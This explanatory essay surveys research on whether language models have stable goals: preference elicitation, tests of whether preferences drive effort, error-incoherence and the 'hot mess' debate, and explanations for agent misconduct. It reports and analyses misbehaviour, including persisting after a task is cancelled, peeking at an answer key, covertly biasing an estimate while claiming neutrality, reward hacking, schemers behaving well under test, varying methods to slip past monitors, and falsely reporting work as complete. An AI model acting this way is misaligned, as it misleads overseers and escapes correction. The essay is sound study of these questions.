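The two answers imply different behavior when someone cancels the job. If the customer calls while the piano is on the fourth floor, movers who care only about following instructions will put it down and ask where to take it. Movers who get paid only when the piano reaches the sixth floor have a reason not to answer the phone. An agent whose aim comes entirely from its instructions should stop as soon as they change, while one that has learned to want tasks finished might carry on or look for a way around the new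 instruction. Carrying on once would be weak evidence of such a desire, because an agent that rarely met cancellations in training might continue out of habit. It would be more worrying if the agent carried on in many unfamiliar settings, using a different method each time.

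## Do current models have stable preferences that guide what they do?

Researchers can quickly test whether a model has goals of its own by asking it thousands of times which of two outcomes it prefers. If the answers are consistent with one another, the model has coherent preferences, at least in what it says. It may not act on them, so researchers also have to check whether the preferences predict its behavior when it is working on something else.

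### A parrot, a cure and a parking fine

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, and each model had to answer "A" or "B" to say which state of the world it would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since a model may favor whichever comes first. For each pair they tried, they calculated the percentage of times the model chose each option.

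They then looked for a set of utilities, one for each outcome, that would reproduce the percentages. This procedure is called utility elicitation. Because the answers vary, the method treats the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, and larger numbers give probabilities closer to 1.

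Suppose a model picks a cure for a rare disease over a parrot 84% of the time, and the parrot over a parking fine 69% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every variance be 0.5, so that the square root equals 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(0.5) about 0.69, so the cure must be 1 point above the parrot and the parrot half a point above the fine. Only the gaps matter, so we can put the fine at 0, the parrot at 0.5 and the cure at 1.5. These utilities imply that the model will pick the cure over the fine Φ(1.5), or about 93%, of the time. If it does, one scale describes all three choices. If it usually picks the fine over the cure, no set of utilities can fit its choices, because its preferences are circular, like those of the agent that kept changing hotels.

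Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences were more transitive. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and his coauthors also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

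Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The evidence for a consistent ranking is good, but a consistent ranking doesn't have to come from wanting anything. A travel guide can contain a consistent ranking of 500 hotels even though the guide has no desires. A model trained on a lot of text about what people like could produce a consistent ranking in a similar way. The researchers found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more closely, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause, which fits this explanation. The format also doesn't allow the answer "I don't mind", so it can't reveal the kind of gap that Thornley described between the egg and the wedding album.

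### Improving one side of the choice

Someone who would rather have a week in Lisbon than a new coat should still choose Lisbon if the hotel gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had a model write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step "ladder" with the original in the middle. After checking that the steps were in order, they kept 100 ladders.

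They compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times for each pair. A ladder and a statement together produce seven win rates, p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>7</sub>, and the model passes if

p<sub>1</sub> ≤ p<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ p<sub>7</sub>.

In other words, it must choose an outcome at least as often when the outcome has improved. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fail, because of the dip at the fifth step. Each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its monotonicity score is the percentage that pass. Some models took the test both with and without "reasoning", which means writing out their thoughts before answering:

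| Model | Score without reasoning (%) | Score with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

When the standard GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99% of the time, even without reasoning, so the failures don't come from confusion about which step is better. Its choices contradicted that order only when it compared the steps with something else.

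Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but not GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Greater size didn't reliably help, since Mini beat the larger standard model with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model's preferences more consistent. They haven't tested this, and three models from one family are too few to show much about the effect of size in general.

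The scoring may also be part of the reason. A model that chooses some statement over every step of a ladder has a flat curve, which passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves on average, which may have raised its score. A model that is nearly indifferent between the two options can fail because of one stray answer out of 20. So a larger model could score lower because more of its choices are close, even if its preferences are no less orderly.

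Other measures in the study show more consistency. On average, the best-fitting curve that never goes down matched the win rates closely, with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. So most models favor better versions overall but make small reversals along the way. These reversals count against the idea that a precise utility function underlies every answer. They are weaker evidence that models lack broad preferences, because a model can misorder two adjacent versions and still reliably prefer a cure to a parking fine.

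### Would a model work harder for something it prefers?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would make an effort to bring about the outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the elicitation with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. Rankings fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the rest, so by the usual standard these models had very coherent preferences.

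The researchers then had each model write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese into English. The instructions described a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake, and another with an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was at stake in each.

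Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. If the models cared about the prizes, those entries should have won more often. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit, and bigger gaps between the two prizes made no difference. The models did no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when there was no prize.

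The models were able to write better entries, and the judges were able to tell. When the researchers added a plea to make a strong effort, quality improved in 25 of the 28 combinations, and entries written with the plea won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, though less. Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, and these won only 40.5% of the time against entries for a competition with no sponsor. So a prize can affect the work, but this effect may be a mild form of the refusals that developers train into models.

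One could object that a good surgeon has preferences even though she operates as carefully on patients she dislikes as on patients she likes. That's true, but we would be surprised if she operated better whenever a colleague asked her to try hard and no better than usual on her own child. The models also may not have believed in the prizes. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, *do llms have desires*, a commenter remarked that it is hard to tell an AI realistically that lives depend on an essay. One of the researchers agreed, saying that more explicit hints about what they wanted would themselves change the model's behavior.

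Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that a model is motivated to bring those outcomes about. That seems right for these models and tasks. It makes GPT-4o's apparent exchange rate for human lives less worrying, since such a ranking may affect only how the model answers more questions about rankings.

### Preferences that do affect behavior

Other experiments have found that preferences do affect behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five leading models ranked 72 organizations and other entities, then asked the models for advice on donations. The correlations between the advice and the rankings were 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. This is not very surprising, because asking which of two charities someone should support is close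 to asking which one the model prefers. Stronger evidence is that the models refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

The link weakened when the models were given tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the entity highly, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools.

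The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 more often picked the activities it had rated higher, with a correlation of 0.82. Giving it a clock as a source of random numbers reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because it often looked at the time before deciding which option that time stood for. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

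In another experiment, a user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on the answer. In one run, an answer below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million before settling on 36 million. It repeatedly wrote that it was ignoring the bet as it made these revisions.

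These results matter for the argument from unreliability because answers that look erratic can still contain a consistent preference. A user who saw only one choice, or one noisy estimate, would miss it. The preference shows up when researchers compare thousands of answers, or ask the same question with the good and bad causes swapped. It doesn't have to be selfish or sinister. Betley and colleagues suggest that it may partly come from training models to weigh their values against a user's instructions, for example when they refuse a harmful request. They also can't rule out that the models were choosing the activities they thought best for the user.

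A smaller experiment in the same paper measured persistence. The researchers asked models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to various recipients, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Models tended to try more often for recipients they said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With fewer than 20 recipients, the lowest correlation could easily be due to chance. But the experiment suggests that preferences can affect effort, unlike the writing competition, where they made no difference.

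One possible explanation is that preferences matter most when a task gives the model an obvious decision, such as which activity to name or when to give up. When writing an essay, the model has no single moment at which to favor one cause. Zhou and Ackerman also tested different models, leaving out the most advanced ones because of the cost. Nobody has yet run both experiments on the same models, so we can't tell which difference matters.

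Questions about preferences may also be a poor way to find the ones that guide behavior. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which players' interests conflict, including one about a shared resource that players can use up. They inferred what each model valued from its moves, while allowing for shortsighted planning, repeated moves and occasional lapses. Preferences measured with standard choice tests didn't consistently predict how a model would play, but a description of a model fitted to its play in one game helped predict its play in the others.

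However, the researchers had told the model which kind of person to act as, such as one who cares about the environment, so the experiment doesn't show that the preferences behind this play were the model's own. Abels and colleagues may instead have found that the model keeps consistently to a role it is given.

### An agent in a maze

Another way to study goals is to give an agent one and watch how it pursues it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave the model a text map and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The maps ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The researchers compared each move with the best available one.

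The agent always moved correctly on open floors, but only 67% of the time in the hardest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a map made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the goal rather than to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it achieved the instrumental goal of fetching the key and reached the final goal in every run.

The agent behaved less sensibly when the key opened nothing. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent still pursued its goal, reaching it in nearly all of these runs, but it sometimes went off course toward the key.

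The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. They found a blurry version of it, with the agent and the goal usually within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves were right according to this blurry map. Some of its errors therefore look like attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map.

The 58% figure needs some caution. There are only four possible moves, so some wrong moves would match the reconstructed map by luck. The agent's moves also fitted the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one. And when the researchers altered the model's activations, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they haven't established that the agent uses the reconstructed map to choose its moves. Even so, an observer who saw only the agent's route couldn't tell whether it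 had stopped pursuing the goal or was wrong about where the walls were.

The instructions supplied the goal in the maze, just as the customer supplied the piano movers' goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals. Players of an alchemy game could try to make any of six potions in each of 144 rounds, and had to discover the recipes. The 175 human players tended to explore and gradually learned to make different potions. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were very similar.

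When nobody set a goal, copies of a model tended to fall into the same routine, so their choices don't seem to have been random from run to run. But the game had no stakes, which means we can't infer from it whether a model has ambitions, and the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best.

### What these tests can miss

Neither the ladder test nor the writing competition included a model from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families. If preferences start to guide behavior as models improve, these experiments may have been too early to detect it. The evidence for such a trend is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to act on their highest utility, but Betley and colleagues generally found less bias in more recent models.

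Short tests can also miss effects that build up. Suppose a purchasing agent chooses one of two suppliers 51% of the time. A test of 100 choices would probably not reveal this preference, but over 100,000 orders the favored supplier would get about 2,000 more than its rival. Zhou and Ackerman's confidence interval does not rule out a preference this small. A goal might also appear only after hours of work, when the agent has acquired tools, made plans and run into obstacles. Choosing between a parrot and a parking fine creates none of those conditions, and a 30-move maze creates few of them.

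A model's behavior can depend on what has already happened in a conversation. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers. Its replies then showed more signs of frustration, and the rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Whether or not the model felt anything, a test that starts every conversation afresh would have recorded only how it behaved before the rejections.

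Jhaveri and colleagues therefore recommend giving models a history of successes and failures before testing them. They expect preferences and personalities to become more stable as developers train models for consistency and for long tasks, but they note that current models' personalities still drift over long sessions. An agent might start a job with one set of priorities and finish it with another, and a questionnaire at the start wouldn't reveal the change. A questionnaire would also reveal little about a model that recognized it and gave the answers its developers hoped for. Cases of misconduct in real use avoid some of these problems, but they happened under uncontrolled conditions.

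## When models fail, do they fail consistently or at random?

A model's mistakes are also evidence about its goals. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. If an agent's mistakes lead to a different outcome on each attempt, a hidden goal explains them poorly. Some researchers expect even very advanced AI to fail mostly in this inconsistent way, which would support the everyday objection.

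### The hot mess hypothesis

In a 2023 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, or that "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess". He wrote that fears of misaligned AI assume a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly undermine themselves. Language models also seemed incoherent to him, because when they did something unexpected, it was almost never in pursuit of a clear goal of their own.

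To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked on both neuroscience and machine learning. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals and plants, well-known people, and institutions. Five ranked the entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence; one person did two of these jobs. He asked the six ranking coherence to judge how well an entity's behavior could be explained as optimizing a single utility function, how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining mess.

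In each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the judges disagreed widely about coherence, which made Sohl-Dickstein suspicious of what the question measured. He called the survey a pilot experiment.

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* measured people's opinions about coherence, not coherence itself, as readers on LessWrong pointed out. The judges may have been rating simplicity. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when it is thirsty, but people may call the tree coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does. The judges also rated smarter institutions as less coherent, which could come from how people choose examples. An institution can become famous by being clever or by being single-minded, and obscure ones that are neither don't come to mind. The two qualities could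 therefore be negatively correlated among famous institutions even if they were unrelated among institutions in general.

Another reader rewrote the argument from the point of view of an amoeba, which concludes that humans are too muddled to threaten amoebas. Humans kill them anyway by pouring bleach down the drain. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grew tenfold while that fraction halved, the agent would still be five times as effective.

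### Splitting an error in two

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his hypothesis as a prediction that variance, and not bias, would dominate the mistakes of superintelligent systems. In January 2026 he and others tested this version on language models. Hägele and colleagues start from a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model deviates from the right answer in the same way every time, while a score near 1 means that its deviations have almost no common direction. Because the score describes the makeup of the error rather than its size, a model can make far fewer mistakes than another and still be more "incoherent".

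The study uses several versions of the decomposition, and the one based on squared error is the easiest to follow. Let y be the correct answer, f the model's answer on one attempt, and f̄ its average answer over many attempts. Writing E for the average over attempts,

E‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

where the first term on the right is bias² and the other is the variance. On a question with four options, we can write an answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If A is correct, then y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and each wrong choice adds a squared error of 2. Five ways of answering give these results:

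| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |
| Never A, but B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Of the two models that are right 90% of the time, one makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong and the other errs at random, yet they score 0.90 and 0.93. The model that is never right and spreads its answers across the wrong options scores only 0.33, so by this measure it looks much more systematic than the one that repeats a single mistake.

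This is because the score for a single question depends mostly on how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong option. Its variance is 2p(1 − p) and its error is 2(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that picked that wrong option once in a thousand attempts, always for the same bad reason, would score 0.999.

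The measure is more informative when it covers many questions, because Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all the questions by the total error. Of two models that are both 90% accurate, one that always gives the same wrong answers to the same tenth of the questions scores 0, while one that has a 90% chance of getting each question right scores at least 0.90.

A deviation that always appears in a certain context counts as bias if researchers test that context separately. For example, a bookkeeping agent might hide losses whenever the auditor is on vacation. If a test question says the auditor is away, the agent will fail it the same way on every attempt, and the researchers will record bias. If the auditor is away in one out of ten attempts at the same question, they will record mostly variance. If the auditor is always present, they will record no error.

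### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The questions came from GPQA, which covers difficult science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also used SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software, and a set of questions about matters such as whether a model would accept being shut down. For GPQA and MMLU, they drew ten different sets of worked examples to put before each question and made three attempts with each set, so part of the variance comes from changing the examples.

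On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning the model wrote or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. The researchers found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

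This is good evidence that long reasoning and scattered errors occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. A model may reason for longer because it keeps switching between two options. It is also possible that, on many questions, a short argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make any of them look plausible.

In one example from the questions about shutdown, the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. Still, a researcher who asked only once could have reported either that the model wanted to survive or that it didn't mind being switched off.

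In the software experiments, the researchers recorded only which automatic checks the agent's code passed. If the code passes a check with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is again p. This score can't show why the code failed. Two attempts that fail the same check for unrelated reasons count as consistent, while an agent that deliberately fails a check on every tenth attempt looks erratic.

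### Do bigger models make more consistent mistakes?

The study's evidence about the effect of model size is mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors became more coherent on the easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, because variance fell more slowly than bias. The researchers describe this last trend as noisy. They found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models, but the trend on the hardest questions didn't appear in Meta's Llama 3.

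These models are all old, but we can roughly estimate error-incoherence for newer ones from the scores that Kelly and colleagues published for their test of easy questions. If a model gets a question right with probability p, the variance on that question is v = p(1 − p), and the chance of at least one right answer in four tries minus the chance of four right answers is 4v − 2v². So the average variance is slightly more than a quarter of the gap between those two scores. Dividing it by the share of wrong answers gives an error-incoherence of about 0.05 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.15 for Claude Fable 5.2, and 0.25 for both GPT-6 Astra and the much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

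Most of these models' error on easy questions therefore comes from questions they fail repeatedly. We would expect this from Hägele and colleagues' result for easy questions, though it doesn't fit the popular view that AI makes mistakes at random. Repeated failures don't point to hidden goals either, since a model that can't detect the steam above a mug will miscount the mugs every time. The estimate also counts a question that a model always fails as pure bias, even if the model's wrong answers differ.

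### Learning to roll downhill

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal effectively. To study this in a simple setting, they trained small models of their own to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

This describes a bowl in four dimensions, with its lowest point at b. The matrix A sets the shape of the bowl, which curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The researchers generated 20,000 paths down the bowl, each 4,096 steps long, and wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits. The models learned to predict each step the way a language model predicts text. The smallest model had about 47,000 adjustable numbers and the largest about 5 million.

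The researchers then placed each model at 4,096 starting points and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps. The models always used their most likely prediction, so the variance came from the starting points and not from random draws. As the models got larger, they finished nearer the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

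That would be good news if it held for advanced AI, because systems would learn the right goal before they became good at pursuing any goal. But every path in the training data led to the same place in the bowl, so there was no second goal that fitted the training equally well, as there was in the original CoinRun levels. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn an unambiguous goal quickly, but it doesn't show what they learn from ambiguous training.

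### The dispute over "incoherence"

RobertM sharply criticized the study on LessWrong in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, mainly for its use of the word "incoherence". Most people would take an incoherent agent to be one that can't follow a plan consistently, but a system that almost never fails can score very high on the study's measure. He gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its huge "incoherence" should reassure anyone.

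Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would still be a much better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary between copies and over time. That is a fair point about plots that need many copies to work together for months, but it is less reassuring about harm that a single copy can do in an afternoon. In the four-option example, a mistake that occurred once in a thousand attempts scored 0.999 even though it took the same form every time.

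One of the study's authors, replying under RobertM's post, agreed that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author also listed related properties the study hadn't measured, including how few errors a model makes and whether errors within one transcript are correlated. Correlation within a transcript matters a great deal here. If an agent picked up a different wrong aim in each of ten runs and pursued it to the end of that run, its errors would look scattered across runs even though it had been persistent within each one.

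RobertM also objected to the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. He noted that for Gemma 3 on one of the tests, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the study's three kinds of evidence showed a robust link between greater intelligence and greater incoherence. But those two were the 2023 survey and the bowl experiment, while the results for language models, surely the most relevant of the three, were mixed.

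They also disagreed about what bias means. RobertM argued that the smallest models in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, and that it made no sense to call them misaligned. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction between inability and misalignment confusing, since a lack of ability can make a system tend to behave in a certain way. That is true, but the distinction matters for predicting what happens when the system improves. The measure gives the same score to the chess player who brings his queen out too early and the one who was bribed, but lessons would help the first and might only teach the second to hide that he is losing on purpose.

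RobertM thought the study assumed there were no schemers, models that would pretend to be well behaved. Sohl-Dickstein said that a schemer fits the framework easily because it consistently brings about an outcome we don't want, which is bias. He is right about a schemer that acts on its aim during the test, but one that suspects a test and behaves perfectly makes no errors for the researchers to divide into bias and variance.

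Others in the discussion pointed out that randomness can be part of good play. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent is to choose at random, so an expert's moves look like those of someone with no strategy. An AI system trying to get past a monitor might likewise vary its methods to be less predictable. If researchers record only the outcome, such as the money ending up in the wrong account, these varied methods will still count as one consistent result.

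Hägele and colleagues also make a more theoretical argument. They describe language models as dynamical systems, which move from state to state as they write or act. Very few of all such systems optimize one fixed goal, so they think we shouldn't expect AI to do so without considerable effort. RobertM responded with a reply from Claude Opus 4.5, which argued that systems able to write grammatical English are also extremely rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since developers have to work hard for each such property. But developers are already working hard to make agents finish long tasks, so the rarity of optimizers among all possible systems gives little reason to think future AI won't be one.

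Sohl-Dickstein's better argument is that developers are trying to reduce total error, not to choose between bias and variance. More training should make a model both more effective and closer to the goal its developers scored. We then need measurements to find out which kind of error remains. He expects trends measured on small systems to be a better guide to superintelligent ones than thought experiments. Total error has often followed such trends as models have grown, but we can't infer from that alone that the split between bias and variance will too.

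He apologized for the blog post that accompanied the study, which the team had written hastily. Hägele and colleagues have since revised it. They now use the term "error incoherence", describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, and call its link with longer tasks their most robust finding. They also say they can measure bias only where there is a definite right answer, which limits what they can conclude about hidden objectives. These changes answer most of the complaints about wording, but the measure itself is the same.

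### The same situation, the same failure

Agents doing realistic work provide more evidence about whether failures repeat. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that an agent's accuracy can't tell us whether it fails predictably on certain tasks or at random on all of them. They measure the difference by running each task several times. If p<sub>t</sub> is an agent's success rate on task t, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

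(2p<sub>t</sub> − 1)²

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Two agents can both be 80% accurate on 100 tasks but differ in consistency. If the first always passes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, it scores 1. If the second has an 80% chance of passing each task, it scores 0.36. An employer could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

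Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with other measures, such as how well an agent handles a reworded request and whether its confidence matches its results. Across 15 models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose considerably. This suggests agents can become more capable without their failures becoming much easier to predict.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes many agent failures to chance rather than a lack of ability. It argues that an agent should always fail a task it can't do and always succeed at one it can, so agents that succeed only sometimes must fail because of random choices during the run. On 58% of the tasks in a large benchmark, different models used similar sets of tools when they succeeded, with an average overlap above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The paper proposes constraining an agent's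 random choices to keep it close to the path that successful runs share.

Failures can look random only because the circumstances differ. In *Memphis* (2026), agents had to manage a simulated project that involved finding lights, putting them on stands and getting the wiring done on time. A number called a seed fixed the details of each simulation. A model called Sol did the wiring too late on seed 11, stopped looking for lights on seed 13, and improvised unsuitable stands on seed 14. Sol repeated each failure in all three rounds of testing, but someone who pooled the results across seeds would have seen an agent that kept failing in new ways.

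The study is small, and the AI raters that checked the labels disagreed with the researchers about which of Sol's failures was the most common. However, Sol had made the same kind of mistake in an earlier version of the simulator with different code, where 14 of its 16 audited trials failed on improvised stands. These failures are unlikely to reflect a preference for bad stands. Sol seems to have had a few biases, each of which appeared under particular conditions. Such biases can look like random noise when researchers don't repeat the conditions.

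### Asking more than once

If a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, averaging several attempts should cancel some of the errors. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

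In the four-option example, the model that answers A 90% of the time and otherwise B has a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18. Averaging nine of its answers cuts the variance to 0.02, which lowers the total error from 0.20 to 0.04 and error-incoherence from 0.90 to 0.50. If we instead take the majority of five independent answers, the result will be right about 99% of the time. Neither method helps the model that always answers B, because all its answers are the same.

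Averaging is harder to apply to agents because, as Hägele and colleagues note, actions in the world often can't be undone. A company can ask for five estimates of a bill and take the middle one, but it can't pay the bill five times and keep the average result. An agent could still draft several plans and compare them before acting, and it can check its work as it goes. The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to reduce incoherence too. When they used the models' own settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more opportunity to notice mistakes and backtrack.

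Voting among copies of a model therefore reduces scattered errors but not repeated ones. Developers who use it will get more reliable systems, but a larger share of the remaining errors will occur in every attempt. If a wrong goal causes any of those errors, voting won't remove them.

### When the target is wrong

The study has a further limitation, which Hägele and colleagues point out themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

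bias = bias<sub>mesa</sub> + bias<sub>spec</sub>

Bias<sub>mesa</sub> is the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded. Bias<sub>spec</sub> is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. The researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful bias<sub>spec</sub>, because a science question has a right answer and the bottom of a bowl is easy to define. They worry that when developers specify the objective badly, bias<sub>spec</sub> would dominate the error as models became more capable and the other sources of error shrank towards zero.

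Suppose a customer-service agent is scored on closing cases. Its bias² is 0.02, all of it because the scoring favors closed cases over satisfied customers, and its variance is 0.18. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is therefore 0.90, and its transcripts would show mostly random mistakes, such as refunds sent twice and polite replies to the wrong person. Its developers then train it harder on the same scores, which leaves the bias unchanged. If the variance falls to 0.02, error-incoherence falls to 0.50, and if the variance falls to 0.002, error-incoherence falls to 0.09. At that point the agent makes far fewer mistakes, and nearly all the harm it still does comes from talking customers out of their complaints.

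Real scoring is often imperfect in this way, as it was for the models that learned to cheat on their coding tasks. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals. Their results are some evidence that a model will not invent its own goal and pursue it in the same way on every attempt. They are much less reassuring about a goal that developers reward by accident, because more training on the same scores would make the model pursue it more consistently.

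## What lies behind the misconduct seen in current AI agents?

An agent trained on imperfect scores may learn to pursue the wrong thing, but its developers can't infer its aim from its mistakes alone. Suppose a company asks an agent to review 60 supplier contracts, and the agent opens 31 of them but reports that it has reviewed all 60. It might have lost count, repeated a habit from training, tried to make its work look successful, or carried out a plan of its own. Each explanation fits the report, but they give us different expectations of how the agent will handle the next 60 contracts.

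### Four explanations for 29 unread contracts

Random slips don't favor one kind of error, so the agent should sometimes report a gap when it has read everything. A trained habit is a fixed response to certain circumstances, such as stopping when a job gets long and ending with a confident summary. An agent that pursues apparent success is more flexible and does whatever makes its work look good to the person or program checking it. An agent with a hidden long-term goal would skip contracts only when that served the goal, such as when reading one would lead the company to restrict the agent's access to the payment system.

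| Explanation | When it happens again | What the agent conceals | How it responds to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
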